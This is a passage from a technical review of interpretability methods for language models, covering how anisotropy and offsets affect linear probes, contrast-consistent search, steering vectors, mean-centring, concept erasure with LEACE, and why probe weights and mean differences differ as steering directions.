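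*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) tests linear probes on hidden states scaled to length 1. These probes were nearly as accurate as probes on raw hidden states, while probes that received only the length were close to chance, so length held little information about the tested concepts. Dividing a whole vector by its length differs from giving each coordinate equal variance, although it can sometimes reduce the relative variance along a dominant direction. In the toy model, where the offset and the dominant direction coincide, it would shrink the standard deviation of coordinate 1 from ten times that of the other coordinates to less than half of theirs.

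The effect of standardization should also depend on the model and layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with very large activations in the middle layers, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two principal components explained 50–90% of the variance in those layers. Models whose activations grew gradually, such as OLMo-1124-7B, needed hundreds. A fixed penalty or a short training run is much more likely to make a probe miss a concept in the first kind of model. Standardization should make little difference in either kind if the probe is trained to convergence on many texts with a weak penalty.

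Tuning the penalty can also make other precautions redundant. Rathmayr and colleagues standardized their hidden states, which had up to 5,120 coordinates, and kept only the first 512 principal components. This is a harsher version of ridge, since it gives every later component a weight of exactly zero. The resulting probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 across four models, and the gap between training and test AUROC fell from 0.087–0.202 to about 0.01. Keeping all the components and tuning the penalty instead did slightly better, but the difference was within the 0.015 margin they had set in advance. The discarded components therefore held little that the probe needed for this task. This need not be true in general, since nearly all the language information in the layers that Holmström and colleagues examined lay outside the two largest components.

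### When a dominant coordinate carries the answer

High-variance coordinates can also be informative. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then classified each text using only the highest-variance coordinate, according to whether its value was above or below a threshold.

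| Model | Average accuracy, full model | Average accuracy, one coordinate | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% | 2.9% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% | 6.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% | 7.5% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% | 16.3% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% | 19.2% |

The relative drops understate the loss, because guessing already gets about half the answers right on a balanced task. On one task, BERT's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 55.6%, a relative drop of 9% that removed about half of its advantage over guessing. GPT-2 still loses very little. Even in BERT, a different outlier dimension sometimes worked. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, using the coordinate with the largest variance reduced accuracy by 23% in relative terms, while using the one with the fifth-largest variance reduced it by only 0.6%.

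Fine-tuning limits how far this result applies to ordinary probing. Training on a task changes the hidden states and may put the answer into coordinates that already vary widely. In GPT-2, the three largest outlier dimensions were the same before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning increased their variance. A probe on an unmodified model would not benefit from that change. Still, the experiment shows that deleting outlier dimensions as noise before probing can discard most of a usable signal. Standardization is safer because it keeps each coordinate and changes only the size of the penalty for using it in a penalized probe.

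### Probes trained without labels

Labels keep a probe from relying on irrelevant variation. In the ridge formula, a component that has no covariance with the label gets a weight of zero, however large its variance. An unsupervised probe can use only the arrangement of the hidden states, where the directions of greatest variance stand out most.

The best-known unsupervised method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The aim is to find out what a model represents as true without relying on human labels, which may be wrong. CCS turns each question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and trains a probe to give them probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true. The loss for each pair has two terms:

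consistency = (p₊ − (1 − p₋))²

confidence = min(p₊, p₋)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term rules out the useless solution in which both are always 0.5.

Before training, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states. Otherwise the probe could satisfy both terms by detecting which word ends the text. Burns and colleagues also divide the states by a single number based on their average length. Later papers write this step as division by a standard deviation. Dividing by a separate standard deviation for each coordinate would equalize the coordinates' variances, but dividing by a single number leaves the ratios between them unchanged.

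Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a supervised probe. Splitting the questions by the sign of the top principal component of the differences between "Yes" and "No" states classified 70.1% correctly, nearly as many as CCS. Most of the success of CCS could therefore come from truth being a high-variance feature of these differences.

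Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found more direct evidence by training probes on Llama-2-7B with one term of the CCS loss at a time. On five datasets where CCS worked well, the confidence term alone gave average accuracies of 81–100%, and the consistency term alone gave 60–70%. A weight vector of fixed length makes confident predictions most easily when it points along a direction in which the hidden states vary widely. On film reviews, the vectors trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine above 0.5 with the first principal component.

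This is consistent with the invariance argument. The CCS loss depends only on the scores and has no penalty on weights, but more than one probe can minimize it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any way of dividing the questions into two groups, some probe achieves the optimal loss and reproduces that division. The proof does not guarantee that the probe is linear or that training will find it. Which solution training reaches depends on where it starts and how fast it moves in each direction, and variance affects that speed.

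The choice of token can determine whether the highest-variance direction tracks truth. Schouten and Bloem compared hidden states at the answer word and at the full stop after it. At the answer word, the top component of the differences classified three of their datasets with 94–100% accuracy. At the full stop, it scored only 51–56% on the same datasets, while a later component scored 92–97%. CCS still scored 92–98% at the full stop, so the consistency term does help it avoid a misleading top component.

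One remedy is to replace variance with a ratio of variances. Schouten and Bloem looked for directions along which the sum of the "Yes" and "No" states varies little relative to the states themselves. Stretching the space changes both variances equally, so it cannot change which direction has the lowest ratio. This method scored 93–99% on the three datasets at the full stop. But it does not guarantee that the direction found represents truth. On a dataset about causes and effects, the most consistent direction in a closely related version of the method seemed to track whether an answer described something pleasant. The second most consistent direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

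### Distracting features and cluster normalization

Farquhar and colleagues showed that another feature can easily displace the intended one. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random. The unsupervised probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%. Methods based on principal components or clustering, and many of the CCS runs, separated the prompts by the random word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict it.

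It is not obvious why this happens, because both texts in a pair end in the same random word, which should cancel when the probe compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, offer an explanation. Suppose the hidden states of the two answers differ by a vector D_B when the prompt ends in "Banana" and by D_S when it ends in "Shed". Subtracting the averages over the whole dataset removes (D_B + D_S)/2 from each difference. What remains is

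+(D_B − D_S)/2 for "Banana" and −(D_B − D_S)/2 for "Shed"

The remainder has opposite signs for the two words, so it satisfies the consistency term perfectly. If the remainder is larger than the difference between true and false answers, it also becomes the top component.

Their remedy, cluster normalization, averages the two hidden states in each pair and groups the pairs by these averages. Averaging cancels most of the difference between true and false answers, so the groups should reflect other features, such as the random word. The method then centres and rescales the "Yes" and "No" states separately within each group, which removes D_B and D_S individually. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B.

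| Test | Method | Usual normalization | Cluster normalization | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | Top component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | Top component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The improvements are large in three of the four comparisons, but a clear gap to the supervised probe remains. The problem may also be less severe than it appeared in the original experiments. With Mistral-7B, only a few CCS probes learned Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues also tested a related result, in which the prompt only implied an opinion, and could not reproduce it in any of three models.

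Centring can remove the truth signal along with the distraction. If "Yes" is correct for every question in a group, all of that group's "Yes" states share the same shift towards truth, and centring removes it. Each group therefore needs some questions where "Yes" is correct and some where "No" is, which is hard to check without labels.

Cluster normalization also cannot help when there is no distracting group to remove. In a test on common misconceptions, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt introduced the answers as those of a careful professor. Cluster normalization left the scores nearly unchanged, at 0.65 and 0.76. Laurito and colleagues attribute the difference between prompts to a change in the knowledge feature itself, which rescaling the hidden states would not correct.

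## How offsets and unrelated variation enter steering vectors

A probe trained with labels can give an irrelevant direction zero weight, but averaging hidden states keeps whatever the averaged texts share, including the common offset.

Suppose we want to steer the toy model towards concept A, which adds 2 to coordinate 2 and changes nothing else. We take the average hidden state of texts with A as the steering vector, and do the same for an unrelated concept B, which adds 2 to coordinate 3:

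A: (50, 2, 0, 0, …)

B: (50, 0, 2, 0, …)

The cosine similarity between these averages is 2,500/2,504, or 0.998, so we would be steering towards both concepts with almost the same vector. The average for ordinary texts that contain neither concept is (50, 0, 0, 0, …). Subtracting it from both vectors leaves only a shift of 2 on coordinate 2 for A and a shift of 2 on coordinate 3 for B, and the cosine similarity falls to 0.

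The raw average also steers poorly. Scaled to a length of 10, it moves coordinate 1 by almost 10 and coordinate 2 by only 0.4. At full length, it doubles the offset, so a typical state goes from 50 to 100 on coordinate 1. If the next block then normalizes the state back to its usual length, every other coordinate shrinks by about half. This reduces the concept's shift from 2 to about 1 and weakens the other information in the state.

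Offsets are smaller relative to the differences between averages in trained models than in the toy model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports average hidden states for individual vocabulary tokens. In GPT-2's early and middle layers, these averages lay about 0.8 times as far from their common centre as the centre lay from the origin. This ratio, r, was 0.3 in the last layer and 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers of Gemma-2. If two averages with the same r deviate from the centre at right angles to the offset and to each other, their cosine is 1/(1 + r²), which is 0.61 for r = 0.8 and 0.92 for r = 0.3. The toy model exaggerates the problem because its r is only 0.04. But steering vectors are often computed from averages over whole texts, which probably lie closer to the centre than single-token averages do.

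### Mean-centring

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, introduced centring as a step in building steering vectors. They write the hidden state of a text that shows the target behaviour as

h_i = α_i f + b + ε_i

where f is the concept's direction, α_i is how strongly text i expresses it, b is the common offset, and ε_i is everything specific to that text. If the ε_i average to zero, the mean over many texts approaches αf + b, where α is the average strength. Jorgensen and colleagues estimate b by averaging hidden states over general text like the model's training data, and subtract it.

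One experiment made steering vectors from 200 short stories in each of three genres, then ranked every token in the vocabulary by the dot product of its output embedding with each vector. At layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, the raw averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports all gave the same top five tokens: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

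Centring also improved steering with function vectors. A function vector is an average over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, centring the averages raised mean accuracy over six tasks at layer 15 from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English words into French.

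Centring did not help at every layer. Jorgensen and colleagues had expected the largest gains where anisotropy was strongest, but changes in mean cosine from layer to layer did not predict how much centring helped. This may be because mean cosine compares the offset with the total spread of the hidden states, while the harm from a raw average depends on how large the offset is relative to the concept's shift and how later layers respond to extra movement along the offset.

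### What a mean difference keeps

A mean difference needs no centring, as Zeng and colleagues note, because the offset cancels. But the offset is only one of the things that texts contain besides the concept. Let g₁ and g₀ be the average contributions of everything else, such as topic, style and answer format:

μ₁ = b + f + g₁ and μ₀ = b + g₀, so Δμ = f + (g₁ − g₀)

Subtracting one set's average from the other's removes only what is equal on average in the two sets. At layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, the lowest-scoring tokens for both the fantasy and science fiction story vectors included "News", "National" and "USD", even after centring. Jorgensen and colleagues had subtracted the average of web pages, so each genre vector probably also contained the difference between stories and web pages.

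Using other concepts as the reference has a different side effect. If we centre the vectors for concepts A and B on the mean of just those two, they become exact opposites, so steering towards A also steers away from B. With K equally strong, unrelated concepts, the cosine between any two centred vectors is −1/(K − 1), so the effect is small when K is large.

A closely matched reference can remove much more than the offset. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) took hidden states from the last token of prompts that were about to produce the target behaviour. For the concept "dog", a prompt contained an instruction to mention dogs, three example exchanges, and a new question with an answer that stopped just before the word "dog". The matched reference kept only the final question and the unfinished answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the two hidden states had an average cosine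 of 0.77, so most of the full prompt's direction came from the local wording and the offset.

| Model | Plain average | Minus negative examples | Minus matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 29% | 60% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 35% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 58% | 73% |

The percentages are success rates for vectors built by averaging. A response counted as a success if it showed the target behaviour and stayed readable. Ye and colleagues report the best result over a grid of layers and strengths, so the rates would probably be lower if both were fixed in advance.

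Subtraction cannot remove an unwanted feature that always accompanies the desired one. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied a small Llama model that failed every logic question whose correct answer was "contradiction". They built a steering vector from the difference between successful and failed answers, but success and failure coincided almost perfectly with different labels. Accuracy rose to 100% when they applied the vector only to the types of question the model had failed. On questions the model already handled well, the vector reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to many of them. The vector had changed which label the model favored instead of repairing its reasoning.

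### Chance differences along dominant directions

Two sets of texts can also differ by chance, and chance differences are largest along dominant directions. With n texts in each set, a direction along which hidden states have standard deviation s contributes a sampling error of about

s · √(2/n)

to the mean difference. With 50 texts per set, the error in the toy model is about 2 on coordinate 1 and 0.2 on each of the others. The steering vector for concept A therefore has an error on coordinate 1 as large as the concept's own shift, although A has nothing to do with that coordinate. Reducing this error to 0.2 would take 5,000 texts per set. Pairs of texts that differ only in the concept are more efficient, provided both texts in a pair have similar values on coordinate 1.

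Another remedy is to delete the dominant directions from the steering vector. The researcher runs neutral texts through the model, finds the principal components that together carry half of the variance in the activations, and subtracts the steering vector's projection onto them. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, applied this to vectors for 171 emotions in Gemma-2-27B and removed only 18% of the variance among them.

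In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested whether this cleaning improves steering. They subtracted the average of four negative emotion vectors from the average of four positive ones in two small Qwen2.5 models, and measured how far the resulting vector shifted the models' preference between the labels "positive" and "negative". The raw vector had less effect than the best of 50 random directions, while the cleaned vector had more. Cleaning did not consistently improve probes that used the emotion vectors to classify sentiment. Those probes assign a trained weight to each emotion score, so they may already be able to cancel some of the shared noise.

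Deleting dominant directions can also delete part of the concept. In the toy model, the original concept shifts coordinate 1 by 4 and coordinate 2 by 2, so deleting coordinate 1, the dominant direction, would remove the larger shift.

### A planted topic

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) skewed the topics in the training data to test how much an unrelated feature can harm steering. For ten concepts from AXBENCH, they grouped the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They scored the steered text from 0 to 2 for how well it combined the concept with fluency and relevance to the instruction.

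The first steering vector they tested was the average for the target concept minus the mean of all the concepts' averages. Its score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed one. In the skewed case, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so 72% of its squared length lay along that direction. Deleting the topic direction, which required topic labels, raised the score to 0.583, so the planted topic explains essentially all of the loss.

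Xenos and colleagues also proposed a remedy that needs no topic labels. For each concept, they compute a matrix S, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over its texts, where μ_G is the mean of all the concepts' averages. They then form

A = S_target − r · (average of S over the other concepts)

and project the steering vector onto the few eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. This favours directions along which the target's texts deviate strongly and the other texts do not. The projected vector scored 0.543 on the skewed data, 88% of its score on the balanced data, and had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction.

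The method can identify a topic as unrelated to the target concept only if the other concepts' texts also vary along it. A topic that appeared only with the target concept would look like part of the concept. Performance also depends on the number of eigenvectors and the weight r. In the main AXBENCH comparison, the method scored 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B when Xenos and colleagues tuned both for each concept and 0.61 when they kept both fixed, which was still higher than any other steering method's score.

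### When the first principal component misses the concept

Some researchers steer with the first principal component of the differences within contrastive pairs. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the mean, which here is the shift they are looking for. Im and Li describe the extreme case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector, but the differences have no variance, so the first principal component is undefined.

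The table shows which direction the analysis finds for concept A in the toy model, with the average squared difference along each coordinate in brackets.

| Pairs | Mean subtracted first | Mean kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random texts | Coordinate 1 (200, against 2 elsewhere) | Coordinate 1 (200, against 6 on coordinate 2) |
| Texts with equal values on coordinate 1 | No preferred direction (2 on coordinates 2 to 100) | Coordinate 2 (6, against 2 elsewhere) |

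The concept can be recovered only from matched pairs, and only if the mean of their differences is kept. One way to keep the mean is to include every difference twice, once with its sign reversed, as *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) does. The paper supports its choice of the resulting vectors with a comparison in which its "empathetic" and "formal" directions had a lower average cosine (0.41) than the corresponding mean differences (0.53). But a low cosine is weak evidence of quality, because adding independent noise to two vectors would also lower it.

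Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Mean differences averaged 75% accuracy on two-choice questions across the behaviours, compared with 53% for the first principal components of the differences. In a plot of the hidden states for one behaviour, the two classes differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component.

In Ye and colleagues' main comparison, by contrast, the first principal component of centred differences was the strongest method. This may be because the concept's strength, α_i, varied between pairs. Subtracting the mean removes only the average shift, so a concept that is strong in some pairs and weak in others can still dominate the remaining variance. The scaling of the steering vectors may also have mattered. Im and Li gave the principal component a length of 1 and multiplied it by at most 3, while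 the mean difference kept its natural length. Ye and colleagues chose a range of strengths for each method separately. The first principal component is therefore not always a poor steering vector, but whether it finds the concept depends on what else varies between the pairs.

### Removing a direction: zero or the mean?

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers often remove it while the model runs. With u as a direction of length 1, they can set the component along u to zero or to its mean:

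zero: h → h − (u · h)u

mean: h → h − (u · (h − μ))u

In the toy model, setting coordinate 1 to zero moves the average hidden state by 50, while setting it to its mean leaves the average unchanged and moves individual states by about 10. Both make the coordinate constant, which removes all the information it carried about the text. But zero is five standard deviations from the coordinate's mean, and later layers may work poorly with a value they almost never received in training. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warns that zeroing can therefore make a direction look important when the model only needs a typical constant there. The same ambiguity affects the experiments that disabled outlier dimensions by setting them to zero.

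The same problem arises when researchers switch off whole attention heads or feed-forward blocks. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared both replacements while searching for the smallest part of a model that could still perform a task. With zeros, maintaining performance required keeping more components.

Zeroing activations can be safer than setting them to their mean. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage. This is probably because many units in such networks are often exactly zero, which makes zero a more typical value than the mean. Massive activations cause a similar problem in language models, because averaging over all tokens gives a value that no token has, so the first token needs a separate mean.

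Removing a direction that contains much of the offset also changes the hidden states more than removing a random direction. Khan and colleagues corrected for this by removing only part of the hidden states' component in the space of their emotion vectors, so that the size of the change matched that of removing a random space. This partial removal still lowered accuracy on tweets more than removing the random space did, by 2.4 percentage points in one model and 1.1 in the other. On film reviews the extra loss was about 0.6 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

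### Concept erasure

Concept erasure aims to remove a concept so thoroughly that no linear probe can recover it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that this happens exactly when all classes have the same mean hidden state. Many transformations achieve this, and theirs, also called LEACE, changes the hidden states least on average. For two classes, the formula simplifies to

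h → h − Δμ · (w · (h − μ)) / (w · Δμ), with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

The vector w is the Fisher discriminant. LEACE uses it to measure how far a hidden state deviates along the concept, then subtracts a matching amount of the mean difference. Because the formula uses h − μ, the average hidden state does not change.

The table compares LEACE with simpler ways of removing the toy model's original concept. All three methods give the two classes the same mean.

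| Method | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Set the component along Δμ to zero | 2,085 |
| Set the component along Δμ to its mean | 85 |
| LEACE | 9.8 |

Keeping the mean avoids moving the offset. LEACE also avoids deleting most of the unrelated variation on coordinate 1, which makes up most of the remaining 85. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that zeroing the component is already optimal when the hidden states have a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. The extra terms in LEACE therefore correct for anisotropy. Researchers studying refusal have made a similar case for a constant term, describing refusal as an affine function of the hidden state.

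*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for the hidden states used to fit the transformation, but not necessarily for new ones. It also covers only linear probes, so later layers might still recover the concept nonlinearly.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. They compared LEACE with SAL, an earlier method that has no constant term and ignores correlations between coordinates. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text.

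| Model | Intact | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

If the researchers had used only SAL, they would have greatly overestimated how much the models rely on parts of speech. The comparison does not show how much of the excess came from the missing constant term, because SAL also ignores correlations. Even LEACE probably did some unrelated damage in Pythia-12B, since predicting tokens from their frequencies alone gives a loss of 2.66.

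The method used to remove a concept can also change the layer at which the concept seems to matter most. In BERT, an earlier technique needed 20 rounds of projection to remove part-of-speech information, which deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions and affected predictions most at layer 6. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, had only a mild effect up to layer 8, and lowered accuracy most at layer 11.

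## Why the best probe is often a poor steering direction

LEACE measures a concept along one vector, the Fisher discriminant, and moves the hidden state along another, the mean difference. Researchers who steer a model with the weights of a trained probe use the first vector both to measure the concept and to move the hidden state. This is harmless if hidden states vary equally in every direction, because the two vectors are then parallel, but in anisotropic hidden states they can be almost perpendicular.

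### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met the same problem in brain recordings. They train classifiers on signals from many sensors, and a large weight looks like evidence that a sensor picks up the brain activity of interest. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this can be wrong. Suppose one sensor records the signal s plus a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance:

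x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although it records none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues call weights that extract a signal a filter. A pattern describes how the recordings change when the signal changes. Here only the first recording changes, so the pattern is (1, 0).

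Adding the pattern to the recordings raises the signal by 1 and leaves the heartbeat unchanged. Adding the filter raises x₁ by 1 and lowers x₂ by 1, which raises the signal by 2 and lowers the heartbeat by 1. A filter therefore works well for reading a signal, but using it to change the signal also changes whatever the filter was cancelling.

The sensor with no class signal can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ by 3 on the first sensor and not at all on the second, but the noise in the two sensors is correlated. The best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Its score correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone, because the second sensor helps cancel the noise.

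### From the discriminant back to the mean difference

For a language model, a probe's weight vector is a filter and the mean difference is a pattern. Haufe and colleagues prove that every filter w has exactly one matching pattern:

a = Σw / (wᵀΣw)

The numerator Σw is the covariance of each coordinate with the score w · h, and the denominator is the variance of the score. For the Fisher discriminant, w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. The full covariance Σ contains the variation within the classes and the distance between their means. If a share π of the texts contains the concept,

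Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π) ΔμΔμᵀ

Multiplying this by the discriminant gives

Σw = Δμ + π(1 − π) Δμ (ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ) = (1 + π(1 − π) ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ) · Δμ

The factor in front of the last Δμ is a scalar, so the Fisher discriminant's pattern points exactly along the mean difference.

In the toy model, the discriminant is (0.04, 2) on the first two coordinates and the mean difference is (4, 2). The cosine between them is 0.47, an angle of about 62 degrees. Multiplying the discriminant by the covariance matrix gives (8.16, 4.08), which is 2.04 times the mean difference.

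A filter and its pattern are parallel only if the filter is an eigenvector of Σ. Every filter is an eigenvector when the variance is equal in all directions. As the toy model shows, the two vectors can point in different directions even when the coordinates are independent, if the coordinates have different variances.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared filters and patterns in image-recognition networks. They inserted known concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and treated the resulting change in the hidden state as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of networks trained on three datasets, the pattern had a higher cosine with this direction, while the filter better separated images with and without the concept. Rescaling the coordinates brought the filter closer to the true direction, but the pattern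 was still closer.

This comparison favored the pattern, because the pattern is the difference between the average hidden states with and without the concept, and the true direction is also a difference between hidden states with and without it. The result confirms that patterns describe how a concept changes the hidden state, but it does not show which of those changes affect the later layers.

### What later layers respond to

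The effect of steering depends on how the rest of the network responds to the hidden state h. Suppose that response is linear, r · h for some vector r. Adding a unit vector v to h then changes the response by r · v. The table gives this change in the toy model for three choices of r.

| Later layers respond to | Steering along the probe | Steering along the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
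| Coordinate 2 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| The sum of both | 1.02 | 1.34 |

The algebra of filters and patterns explains why the two directions differ, but only experiments can show which one steers better. A trained network might read the concept the way a good probe does, since the noise on coordinate 1 would otherwise disturb its behaviour. In that case, the probe would be the most efficient steering vector for its length.

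### Between the discriminant and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions instead of only the two extremes:

w_λ = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1

As with a ridge probe, a direction computed with a small λ corrects for the spread within each class, and increasing λ turns it towards the mean difference. Because variances differ so much between models, λ is expressed as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate. The tests covered 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference itself.

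Sadeghi and Becker tested the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, each with true and false answers, and measured how much steering changed the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews. They cut each held-out review after 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured how much steering shifted the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

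They compared all directions at the same side effect, so that none could score higher merely by disturbing the model more. They set that level to the side effect of a mean difference scaled to 10% of the hidden state's length, or 1% in Gemma.

In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near λ = τ. AUROC was 0.96–0.98 there and 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at τ had 21% of the mean difference's steering effect in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma.

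Sadeghi and Becker account for most of this with a simple calculation, which assumes that only the component of the added vector along the mean difference Δμ affects behaviour. The directions at the probe end had a cosine of 0.25–0.46 with Δμ and, with the side effect held fixed, could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as Δμ. Across the 14 directions, the predicted steering effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.91–1.00. For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, the later layers therefore seem to respond to movement along Δμ, while most of the probe's length is in other directions.

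The result also held at other depths. A sweep tested six directions at ten layers per model, and the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all. The criterion allowed the two sets of best directions to overlap, but they did not in 55 of the 59 cases. These cases come from only three models and two concepts, so they are far from independent.

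### The sentiment exception

For sentiment, the best probe had 99–111% of the mean difference's steering effect. An intermediate direction steered better than both. When Sadeghi and Becker chose this direction on one half of the held-out reviews and tested it on the other, its effect was 27–56% stronger than that of the mean difference.

Much of this exception arose because the probes used up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompts contained only 24 words and the added phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with the same texts for both, the gain from an intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at τ now had only 22–54% of the mean difference's effect on sentiment.

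The table shows which values of λ worked best. Each range includes every tested value whose result was within one standard error of the best result.

| Concept and model | Probing, original texts | Steering, original texts | Probing, matched texts | Steering, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ–3τ | 316τ | τ–3τ | 100τ–316τ |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | τ–3τ | 100τ |
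| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.3τ–τ | 3τ–10τ |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 32τ | 100τ–316τ |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 3τ–10τ | 32τ–316τ |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 3τ | 10τ to Δμ |

The best steering direction is always closer to the mean difference than the best probe is, but with matched sentiment texts the ranges for steering and probing are only one step apart on the tested grid. The 22–54% figure is for the direction at τ, which was no longer the best sentiment probe, so it overstates how much worse the best probe steers.

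Matching the texts had the opposite effect on truthfulness in Gemma. It required removing an instruction from the steering prompt, which cut the mean difference's steering effect by about two thirds. The direction at τ then had 130% of that reduced effect, so the probe steered better than the mean difference. The best direction for steering was still not the best one for probing.

The gap was also smaller for the third concept, "unknown". Steering towards it makes a model decline to answer. On wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, steering with the chosen probe had 73–100% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. How much worse a probe steers than the mean difference therefore depends on the concept, the model and the prompt.

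Anisotropy can also harm the mean difference itself, as it did in Gemma. The mean difference there had an AUROC of only 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment, but steering with it still changed the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of the mean difference along directions that neither reveal the concept nor steer it. Variation along these directions made the mean difference a poor probe, but the part that carried the concept could still steer.

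### Moving directions between models

Probes and steering vectors also need different treatment when researchers move them from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from the hidden states of model A to those of model B on neutral text, and a separate map in the reverse direction. A steering vector δ is a change in a hidden state, so it goes through the forward map. A probe w assigns scores to hidden states, so it has to go through the transpose of the reverse map:

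δ_B = M_A→B δ_A and w_B = (M_B→A)ᵀ w_A

A direction can lose most of its accuracy or steering effect when it is moved between models with the wrong rule. Probes moved into Gemma reached 86–91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes under the probe rule, but at most 17% under the steering rule. Gemma's mean difference, moved into the other two models, had 62–81% of the effect of their own mean differences under the steering rule, but almost none under the probe rule.

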